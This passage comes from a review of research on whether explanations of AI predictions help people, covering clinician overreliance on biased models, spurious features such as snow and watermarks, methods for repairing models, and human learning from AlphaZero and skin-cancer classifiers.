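Most of these participants were members of the public, whereas hospitals would give explanations to professionals. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative experiment of this kind, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

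Each clinician saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with AI predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations. Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

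| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left these clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

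The bias was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician following the discounting procedure should have rejected such a prediction. One difficulty may be that shading on an X-ray shows where the important pixels are but not which property of them mattered. Someone who sees colour over a rib has to guess whether the model used the bone's density or the lung behind it.

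A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and a heatmap. The improvement from the predictions was significant, but the further 0.8-point gain from the heatmap was not. The neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for part of the gain.

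Other medical studies look more encouraging because they measured outcomes such as trust and understanding. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, but the survey did not test their decisions. In an experiment it also describes, 118 people saw either counterfactual explanations or heatmaps from one of two attribution methods, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This result justifies testing counterfactuals further, but the participants were not medical experts. The review rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

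*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement described in its title, but all of the advice in the experiment was correct. In the numerical example, that design would include only the 80 cases on which the AI was right. Accuracy on those cases rises from 90% to 97.5%, but the design would leave out the eight extra mistakes on the other 20. The paper's authors acknowledge that accepting wrong advice has different implications, and recommend testing it.

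### What pooled results cover

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes an earlier meta-analysis that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds of papers. The pooled results showed no significant difference in accuracy between people who had AI advice with explanations and people who had the advice alone. Nine varied studies cannot show that the effect is zero, but they make a large and general benefit unlikely.

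Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) describe *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, their review of 62 studies, as a meta-analysis, but the studies differed too much for them to pool any effects. Instead, they report how often researchers took steps such as involving clinicians or testing explanations. They found a lack of research on clinicians' trust and on how explanations work in real settings. There is therefore less evidence that explanations raise doctors' trust than the number of papers suggests.

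Neither review gives a pooled estimate of overreliance, and an estimate of trust could not replace one. In their own experiment, Pafla and colleagues gave 136 people an AI's answers to questions about short texts, with either one of several kinds of explanation or no explanation. People who trusted the AI more and liked its explanations more did worse. Heatmaps made with integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who saw them had the highest average score. The differences in score between groups were not significant.

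The researchers had made the AI wrong half the time, so trusting it was bound to lower people's scores. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the people who trusted it most would probably have scored best. The experiment still shows that picking an explanation by popularity can be misleading, because users would have voted against the one whose viewers did best.

Stated trust can also depend on presentation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1, for a cancer-risk tool. The format of an explanation often affected trust more than its content did. A developer could therefore raise trust by redesigning the screen, without changing the model or the information people receive about it.

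### Why the results differ

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed people a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggested exit, which was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the main experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. Without explanations, people followed more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the path made no difference to overreliance on the small mazes (10 by 10 squares), because people could easily solve those themselves. It also made no difference on the medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted it would. On the large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose.

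Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort that checking takes. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it, which takes no effort. An explanation changes behaviour if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem. In a huge maze, for example, following a highlighted line takes far less time than finding the exit. But someone who has to read a passage and then an equally demanding explanation of the AI's answer saves no effort by checking, and may as well accept the answer.

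Other experiments in the series support this account. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to check than a written list of turns such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when people could earn more money for correct answers. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that explanations always make people agree without checking.

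People can check the answer to a maze by seeing whether the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Most uses of feature attribution don't allow such a check. A contribution of −7.7 for asthma, for example, doesn't show whether the model's answer is right. According to Pafla and colleagues, Fok and Weld argue that explanations based on feature importance typically don't let people verify a recommendation. A system that answers a question about a patient's notes can make its answer easier to check by pointing to the sentence it used, so that a nurse can read it and see whether it supports the answer.

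Researchers can also force people to check the AI's output, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct outputs. Participants did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* reports that studies rarely measure cognitive load while users work, so how much effort a display requires is often unknown.

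A harder task can make explanations either more or less useful. People need less help with an easy task, such as the smallest mazes. But if a task is so hard that they can't judge the answer or the explanation, the easiest thing to do is accept both. The largest mazes were hard to solve but easy to check, which is true of few medical decisions.

Professional expertise helps less than one might hope, because people need to know the answer in the particular cases that the AI gets wrong. Ordinary people could correct most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews because those reviews were easy for them. The clinicians with the biased model had far more training, but their own accuracy on the three diagnoses was only 73%, so they often had no firm answer of their own to compare with a wrong prediction.

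The AI's quality then determines whether more reliance raises or lowers accuracy. Persuading people to agree with Pafla's AI was harmful because it was wrong half the time. Persuasion was bound to help with the AI that detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, since people on their own were right only half the time. The effect depends on how accurate the AI is on the cases at hand, not on its overall record. An explanation that made a nurse follow the hospital's risk model more readily could help her with most patients but still mislead her about the 25-year-olds.

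## When a conflict leads to a repaired model

Suppose a nurse sees that a patient's risk score came mostly from the ward code, which she thinks should not count. This conflict has four possible causes, and each requires a different check.

| What may be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model | Test it on data from elsewhere, where the feature may no longer go with the right answer |
| The explanation | Change the feature, rerun the model and see whether the output moves |
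| The user | See whether the feature helps to predict the outcome in data from elsewhere too |
| Nothing, but the model and the user are answering different questions | Compare what the training data recorded with what the user has to decide |

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, sort failed explanations in a similar way and recommend checking first whether the explanation is faithful. Developers can do this without involving users, and it would be a waste to repair a model when only the explanation is at fault.

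To test the ward code, a developer would change only the ward in the record and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, either the explanation was wrong or the model gets the same information from another entry. If the score does change, the model uses the ward, and the dispute is about whether it should. The developer could settle that by testing the model on records from after the hospital has reorganised its wards. If the model does much worse on them, the nurse was right. If the ward still helps to predict which patients come back, she may have to change her mind.

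A model that answers a different question from the user's can pass all of these tests, as one for pneumonia patients did.

### Choosing and cleaning a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. The classifier labeled 94.0% of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

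The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to find out how the classifier would do outside its original data. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| | Held-back posts | New websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the websites, so the original model had learned very little about religion. Anyone choosing between the models by the usual test score would have picked the original.

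The researchers then asked crowd workers, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker compared explanations of up to six words for up to six posts. The researchers tested four combinations of explanation method and way of choosing the posts, with 100 workers for each. Workers were good at picking the better classifier with all four combinations, and best when they saw LIME explanations for posts chosen to cover many important words without repetition.

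Other workers repaired the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten words highlighted, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. A third round produced 250 classifiers. The workers improved accuracy on the new websites, which they had never seen, and the three rounds took just under eleven minutes.

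This is impressive, but the task suited them. Anyone can see that "Host" is not about religion, whereas the people who judged loan applications did not recognise that a women's college stood in for gender. Explanations still seem to have helped where examples alone had not, because Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroups and never noticed the problem.

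### Huskies, wolves and a horse

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad model on purpose. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The resulting classifier labeled an animal a wolf if the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

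| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust in the bad model fell, as it should have. But no comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same questions twice may itself make people suspicious. Participants also never saw a good model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have preserved trust in one.

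A similar fault turned up by accident in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models that were very accurate on this collection. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes credit for the output back through the model to the pixels. For a picture of a horse, the heatmap for one model, a neural network, covered the horse and rider. The heatmap for the other, an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, covered a line of text in the bottom left corner that named the picture's source.

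About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the collection came from the photo website Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark, and that neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed this for many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the heatmap by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

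The "Clever Hans" in their title was a real horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

The neural network had a fault of its own. Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups similar ones. Its groupings for aeroplanes showed that the network partly relied on the plain blue padding the researchers had added to make pictures square. People had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand.

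### Pneumonia and asthma

There have been real patients like the asthma patient with a contribution of −7.7. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

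A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference page of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team asked the doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. As in the invented example, patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care.

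So the rule was faithful and fitted the data, and the doctors were right about asthma. Testing the model at another hospital might not have exposed the problem either, if that hospital also sent its asthma patients to intensive care. The model estimated a patient's risk of death given the care that such patients usually received, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without that care. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

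The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but decided not to use them. The team had found the asthma rule only because another system was readable, and nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same rule, because they could correct it by changing its weight for asthma.

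Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Researchers on the original project had not noticed the latter two patterns. The readable model's AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five models compared, none of which was a neural network.

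### Removing a feature, editing the model or changing the data

Deleting the offending feature and retraining may not repair the model, because another feature may take its place, as inhaler prescriptions could for asthma. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers from the newsgroup posts, the classifier learned to use the names of people who posted often, which would be just as useless on a new website. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining also changes the effects of any remaining features that are correlated with the deleted one.

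Their own model allows a more precise repair because it is a generalised additive model, with some interactions between pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap for a pair of features. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. The researchers shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting a term does not bias the predictions as a whole.

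Suppose a patient's terms add up to −2.2, a risk of 10%, and asthma contributes −0.4. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the total becomes −1.8 and the risk 14%. If she changes it to +0.4 instead, the total becomes −1.4 and the risk 20%. The model isn't retrained, so the other terms don't adjust to compensate. But she can't determine from the data which risk is right, because most of the asthma patients had intensive care. If the term for chronic lung disease has the same problem, she has to edit it separately.

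Developers can repair a model that nobody can read by changing its training data. Caruana and colleagues mention leaving out all the patients with asthma, or recording them all as deaths, though they admit that this would confuse receiving care with dying. Adding counterexamples is usually more sensible. The developer copies a training case, scrambles the irrelevant feature and keeps the correct label. For example, a copy of a horse picture with a random patch in place of the tag is still labeled "horse", which makes the tag less useful to a model trained on both pictures.

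In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tested correction with counterexamples on small pictures of clothes. The shade of a patch in one corner revealed the correct label during training but was random in the test. Without correction, the network scored 97% in training and 48% in the test. One counterexample per picture raised the test score to 82%, and three raised it to 85%.

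### Penalising the wrong reasons

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let the user mark the features that should not matter and penalise the network for responding to them. Training a network means adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Their loss has three parts:

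loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × size of weights

right answers = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log(ŷₙₖ)

right reasons = Σₙ Σ_d [ Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log(ŷₙₖ) ]²

size of weights = Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over the training cases, k over the possible answers and d over the features. The value yₙₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives each answer. The first part is therefore small when the network is confident and right. The third part is a standard way to keep the weights θ small.

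A encodes the user's knowledge. It is 1 where she has marked a feature as irrelevant to a case and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is the gradient of the log-probabilities with respect to that feature. Multiplying by A leaves only the gradients for marked features, so this term doesn't penalize the network for responding to the others.

Ross and colleagues mostly set λ₁ to 1,000. If the derivative for one marked feature is 0.1, the penalty is then 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. By comparison, a correct answer given with 90% probability adds only about 0.1 to the loss. The penalty also falls to 0.1 if the derivative is 0.01. They recommend choosing λ₁ so that the penalty and the loss from the network's answers are about equal. Developers can't choose λ₁ by accuracy on held-back data, as they normally would, because those data contain the same misleading feature. If λ₁ is much too high, the network does no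 better than guessing.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the correct digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, the network did as well as the same network trained on normal digits, which scored 96%.

When nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues train a network, mark the features it responded to most, train another to avoid them, and repeat. An expert can then choose among the networks. On the digits, the second network had already recovered normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks were using the patches again.

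The penalty has a weakness, which is that it only measures the derivative at the training cases themselves. In a network whose output bends sharply, the derivative can be near zero there and large a tiny step away. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest derivative that they can find in a small region around each case:

penalty = λ × max over small ξ of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

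Like A, the mask m marks irrelevant features, and ξ is a small change to only those features. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so they approximate it, for example by trying random changes. They report 20% fewer test mistakes than the best earlier methods, and that marking a fifth of the training examples could be enough.

### Correcting explanations as the model learns

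Schramowski and colleagues have the user correct the model during training. The model selects a case and shows the user its prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the right answer. If it is right for the wrong reason, she marks the part of the explanation that should not count, and the software turns her correction into counterexamples or a penalty.

The researchers' main example was a network that detected a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. It was 99% accurate on images that recorded many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. Heatmaps showed that it identified diseased leaves by the jelly they lay on, which reflected light differently under infected leaves. A plant biologist decided that the network should never use the background, so the researchers retrained it with a penalty for doing so.

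| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered the score on the original images by four points, but the first score had depended heavily on the jelly. A network trained on the PASCAL horse pictures had likewise relied on the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73% when the researchers prevented this. Such a drop can be acceptable, but a developer can only tell by testing on data without the misleading feature. With ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely.

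They also asked 106 people to watch a simulated AI learn a simple rule about black and white squares. Its accuracy rose to 100% in every group, but people whose AI gave explanations that settled on the wrong rule did not forgive it. The researchers had told everyone the right rule in advance, so participants could recognize a wrong explanation. The biologist could do this nearly as well with the jelly, but a doctor looking at an unfamiliar pattern in blood tests could not.

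### Steering a model from the inside

Retraining takes time, and a user who suspects a feature may want to test the idea at once. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a tool for this around CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits CLIP's internal representation of a picture into components, many of which have a recognisable subject, such as "woman" or printed text. The tool scores each component's influence on a prediction and gives the user a slider:

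influence = a × ∂y/∂a

new activation = a × (1 + m)

Here a is the component's activation, or how strongly it is present, and y is the model's output for one description. Setting the slider m to −1 switches the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles its activation. The model then runs again. This is the same check as changing a feature and rerunning the model, but the change is made to a component inside the model.

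Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering, worked through two problems. In the first, words written across a picture led CLIP to the wrong answer. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted its guess towards a lower-status job. Participants first saw only the influence scores and example images and then got the sliders.

All eight participants corrected both problems, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. When they had only the scores, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations, and both based it on how plausible the explanations seemed. After steering the model with sliders, six based their trust on how it had responded. That is a better basis than plausibility, but everyone used the sliders second, so practice may explain some of the change.

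The perfect success rate does not show that participants understood why the model was wrong, because the screen displayed the right answer and they could move sliders until the model gave it. One participant did this, fixing the first problem on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the component responsible. Another got "Banana" by strengthening components related to bananas, which does not explain the original error. Seven participants switched off a component they suspected, which is much better evidence that they understood the error.

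Three participants pointed out that correcting one picture does not repair the model, and three worried that changing one component might disturb others. One suggested a score for how a local fix affects the whole model, so that users could judge whether the fix was worth making.

### Faults nobody suspects

Snow, watermarks and words written across a picture are easy to recognise once a heatmap points to them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They planted a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class of X-rays or dog photographs, then trained models on the images. To confirm that a model relied on the feature, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model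 as spurious if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the class with the planted feature.

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when researchers who knew about it examined pictures that had it. A user who has never heard of the tag may only look at pictures without one. Only about a fifth of the PASCAL horse pictures had a tag, so someone who inspects five at random has a one-in-three chance of seeing none. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

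The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers added a tag to pictures for a model that did not use tags, the heatmaps often highlighted the tag, so a developer who trusted them might try to fix a model that did not need fixing.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the spurious model:

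| Explanation | Not told about possible spurious features | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts rejected the model. Someone has to think of a concept before the software can score it, so this method cannot find a fault that nobody has imagined.

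*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less bleak conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanation methods on this task and argues that some may detect unknown spurious features. Even so, developers would be unwise to depend on heatmaps alone, because testing on data from elsewhere can reveal a problem without anyone suspecting a particular feature first. The newsgroup classifier's fall from 94.0% to 57.3% would have alerted its developers even if nobody had noticed the word "Posting".

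## When a conflict leads users to revise their own view

Sometimes the model is right about a surprising feature and the user is wrong. The nurse who objects to the ward code might find out that one ward sends patients home before anyone has arranged their follow-up appointments, so the ward does help predict who comes back. She should then change her mind, though the feature attribution alone would not have been enough reason to.

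### What has to be true first

To begin with, the contribution has to be faithful. If the model never used the ward, its good record is no evidence about wards.

The model also has to be accurate on cases like this one, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the nurse and the model each predict whether 100 patients will return. Both are right about 75, only the model is right about 15, only the nurse is right about 5, and both are wrong about the last 5, so the model is right 90% of the time and the nurse 80%. When they disagree, the model is right in 15 cases out of 20, so she should usually defer to it. But suppose six of those disagreements were about the ward code, and the model was right in only two of them. Six cases are too few to show which of them is more accurate about the ward code, but they give her no reason to abandon her view of it, however accurate the model is on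 other cases.

Finally, the pattern has to hold in data the model was not trained on, such as another hospital's records. A known reason for the pattern also helps. If this evidence is strong enough, the nurse no longer has to rely on the model, and she has used the explanation only to decide what to check.

Even then, she has learned only that the ward helps predict who returns. The asthma pattern was also real, but it didn't mean that asthma was harmless.

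### Sun-damaged skin

Years of exposure to ultraviolet light cause actinic keratoses, skin growths that can become cancerous. Neural networks had proved better than human experts at recognising the pigmented kind. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM to investigate why. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image regions that contribute to a given prediction. They made a heatmap for every image in the network's training set and divided the average heat on the surrounding skin by the average heat on the lesion. This ratio was 0.48 for keratosis predictions and 0.32 for other predictions.

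The skin around a keratosis is a useful clue because the sunlight that causes the keratosis also damages the surrounding skin. Without that link, relying on the surrounding skin would have been the same mistake as using snow to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers suspected that doctors miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, their own account of the work, they attribute this to a habit of seeing only what a quick decision requires.

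They tested the idea on 189 fourth-year medical students with no experience detecting skin cancer. After a half-hour lecture, the students diagnosed 25 pictures. The lecturer then told them about sun damage in the skin around keratoses, and the students retook the same test. Correct diagnoses of keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

No comparison group repeated the test without the clue, so practice may explain some of the gain. The students might also have answered "keratosis" more often just because the lecturer had mentioned it. That should have lowered their scores on the other lesions, but apparently it did not. Six of the 25 pictures showed keratoses, so a gain of 14.8 points on those six would raise the overall score by about 3.6 points, which is nearly all of the improvement.

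The students learned from a sentence and never had to interpret a heatmap. The researchers had used the heatmaps to find where to look, then relied on their medical knowledge to recognise the sun damage there. The paper doesn't report testing whether the network's answer changed when sun damage was edited out of a picture, so the network may have used something else in the skin, such as its colour. This hardly matters for students, because sun damage is a sensible clue whichever feature the network used.

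### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely from games against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for ideas that people did not already have. They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction v in the network's internal numbers, and chose the v that minimises

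‖v‖₁, subject to the concept's constraints

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. The constraints come from example positions and the moves that AlphaZero planned in them. The researchers kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games.

They also checked that such directions affect play. When they pushed the network's internal numbers towards the direction for a familiar chess theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the method finds directions the network uses, though it does not show this for each new concept individually.

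Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first chose moves in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, and after that they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The explanation therefore consisted of examples and lines of play, without feature contributions. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

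| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, one of them by a single puzzle. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero chose it, which is a reasonable standard given the program's strength. But the study had no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to expect odd-looking moves from AlphaZero. To rule this out, the researchers could have shown some players examples of unrelated concepts.

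One puzzle shows what grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking a black pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which justifies the apparently wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". Before the lesson, the grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's four plans for the concept, and afterwards found two. A grandmaster can also check such a line by playing through it, much as people checked the highlighted path through a maze.

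The lesson sometimes failed. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected its move in a new puzzle on the same concept because Black seemed able to stay ahead in material. AlphaZero had calculated that the black rook would be badly placed. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that they preferred familiar strategies. That can be sensible, because AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and is not affected by fatigue, while a human may do better with a slightly weaker plan that is easier to play.

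### What people do when they disagree with an AI

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 laypeople about imagined AI systems that priced houses, predicted diabetes, drove cars or identified birds. Most participants said they would question a prediction that differed from their own expectation. What they would do next varied:

- Some would lose trust and not bother with the explanation, if they were confident in their own judgement.
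- Some would seek a second opinion or ask a human expert.
- Most wanted an explanation so that they could compare the AI's reasons with their own, and then either reject the prediction or adjust their judgement.

One participant wanted to see the criteria behind a house price because the AI might be "checking things that I've never thought about". Others would check whether the AI had all the information they had, and wanted to be able to add anything missing. Checking the inputs is a good first step because a disagreement about them may disappear without anyone changing their mind about what matters.

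Participants were less interested in explanations when the prediction matched their expectation, and one would not "even waste my time" on them. They also said that agreement would make them trust the AI more. Checking explanations only when a prediction is unexpected misses any mistake that the user shares with the model.

A high certainty score could lead people to question their own estimate. One participant said that if the AI were very certain, they would want to know "why my estimation is wrong". That is reasonable if the scores match how often the AI is right.

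The interviews record what people expected to do in imagined situations, and Jin and colleagues don't report how many people chose each response.

### How far a revision spreads

Accepting one surprising prediction can change what a person believes about many other cases. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, give the example of Alice, who believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. She then learns that Charlie does not have insomnia. She could conclude that Charlie isn't worried and keep her other beliefs. But if someone explains that Charlie has a way of coping with worry, she may give up the general rule, and then she can no longer be sure that Diana has insomnia.

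*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with everyday stories of this kind. In the first, 62 people explained the contradictions themselves, and 83% of the classifiable explanations implied changing a rule rather than a fact. In the second, 60 people received explanations from a source described as trustworthy, and 86% of their revisions changed a rule or several statements at once.

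The second result is unsurprising because the explanations described exceptions to the rules. The third experiment is more informative because it replaced each general rule with separate statements about particular cases, so the researchers could count how many statements people changed. Of the revisions made by the 60 participants, 67% changed more than consistency required. In the simplest stories, where one change would have been enough, people made an average of 2.14 changes.

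Generalizing from one case can be rational. If a coping strategy protects Charlie from insomnia, it may protect other people too. None of the stories involved AI, but if people treat a model's explanations the same way, a doctor who accepts that asthma lowered one patient's risk may start to see all her asthma patients differently. She could learn a great deal from one good explanation, but a bad one could lead her to harm patients the model never assessed.

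### Learning the wrong thing

People often revise their answers when they shouldn't. In another part of their study, Tschandl and colleagues showed 155 people, from beginners to experts, an AI's probabilities for seven skin diagnoses. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% when the probabilities were unaltered. When the researchers changed them so that a random wrong diagnosis came first, accuracy fell by a median of 6.3%, and people at every level of experience were vulnerable.

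In a larger group of 302 people, those who seemed confident changed their first diagnosis less often than those who did not (14.7% compared with 37.5%). The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Confident experts rarely needed help, but the least experienced people tended to accept contrary advice even when they were confident.

These people saw no explanations, so the results concern single answers. An explanation can also leave someone with a false belief about the world. One participant in Jin and colleagues' interviews saw that body weight contributed more than exercise to a predicted risk of diabetes, and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. But the contributions were not evidence that losing weight would help more than exercising. Participants often made this mistake when they wanted to improve a prediction about themselves,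 and only a few asked for medical evidence.

Even a correct explanation can leave people with a false belief, as the accurate heatmaps did for some participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

### Comparing the AI's choice with the user's

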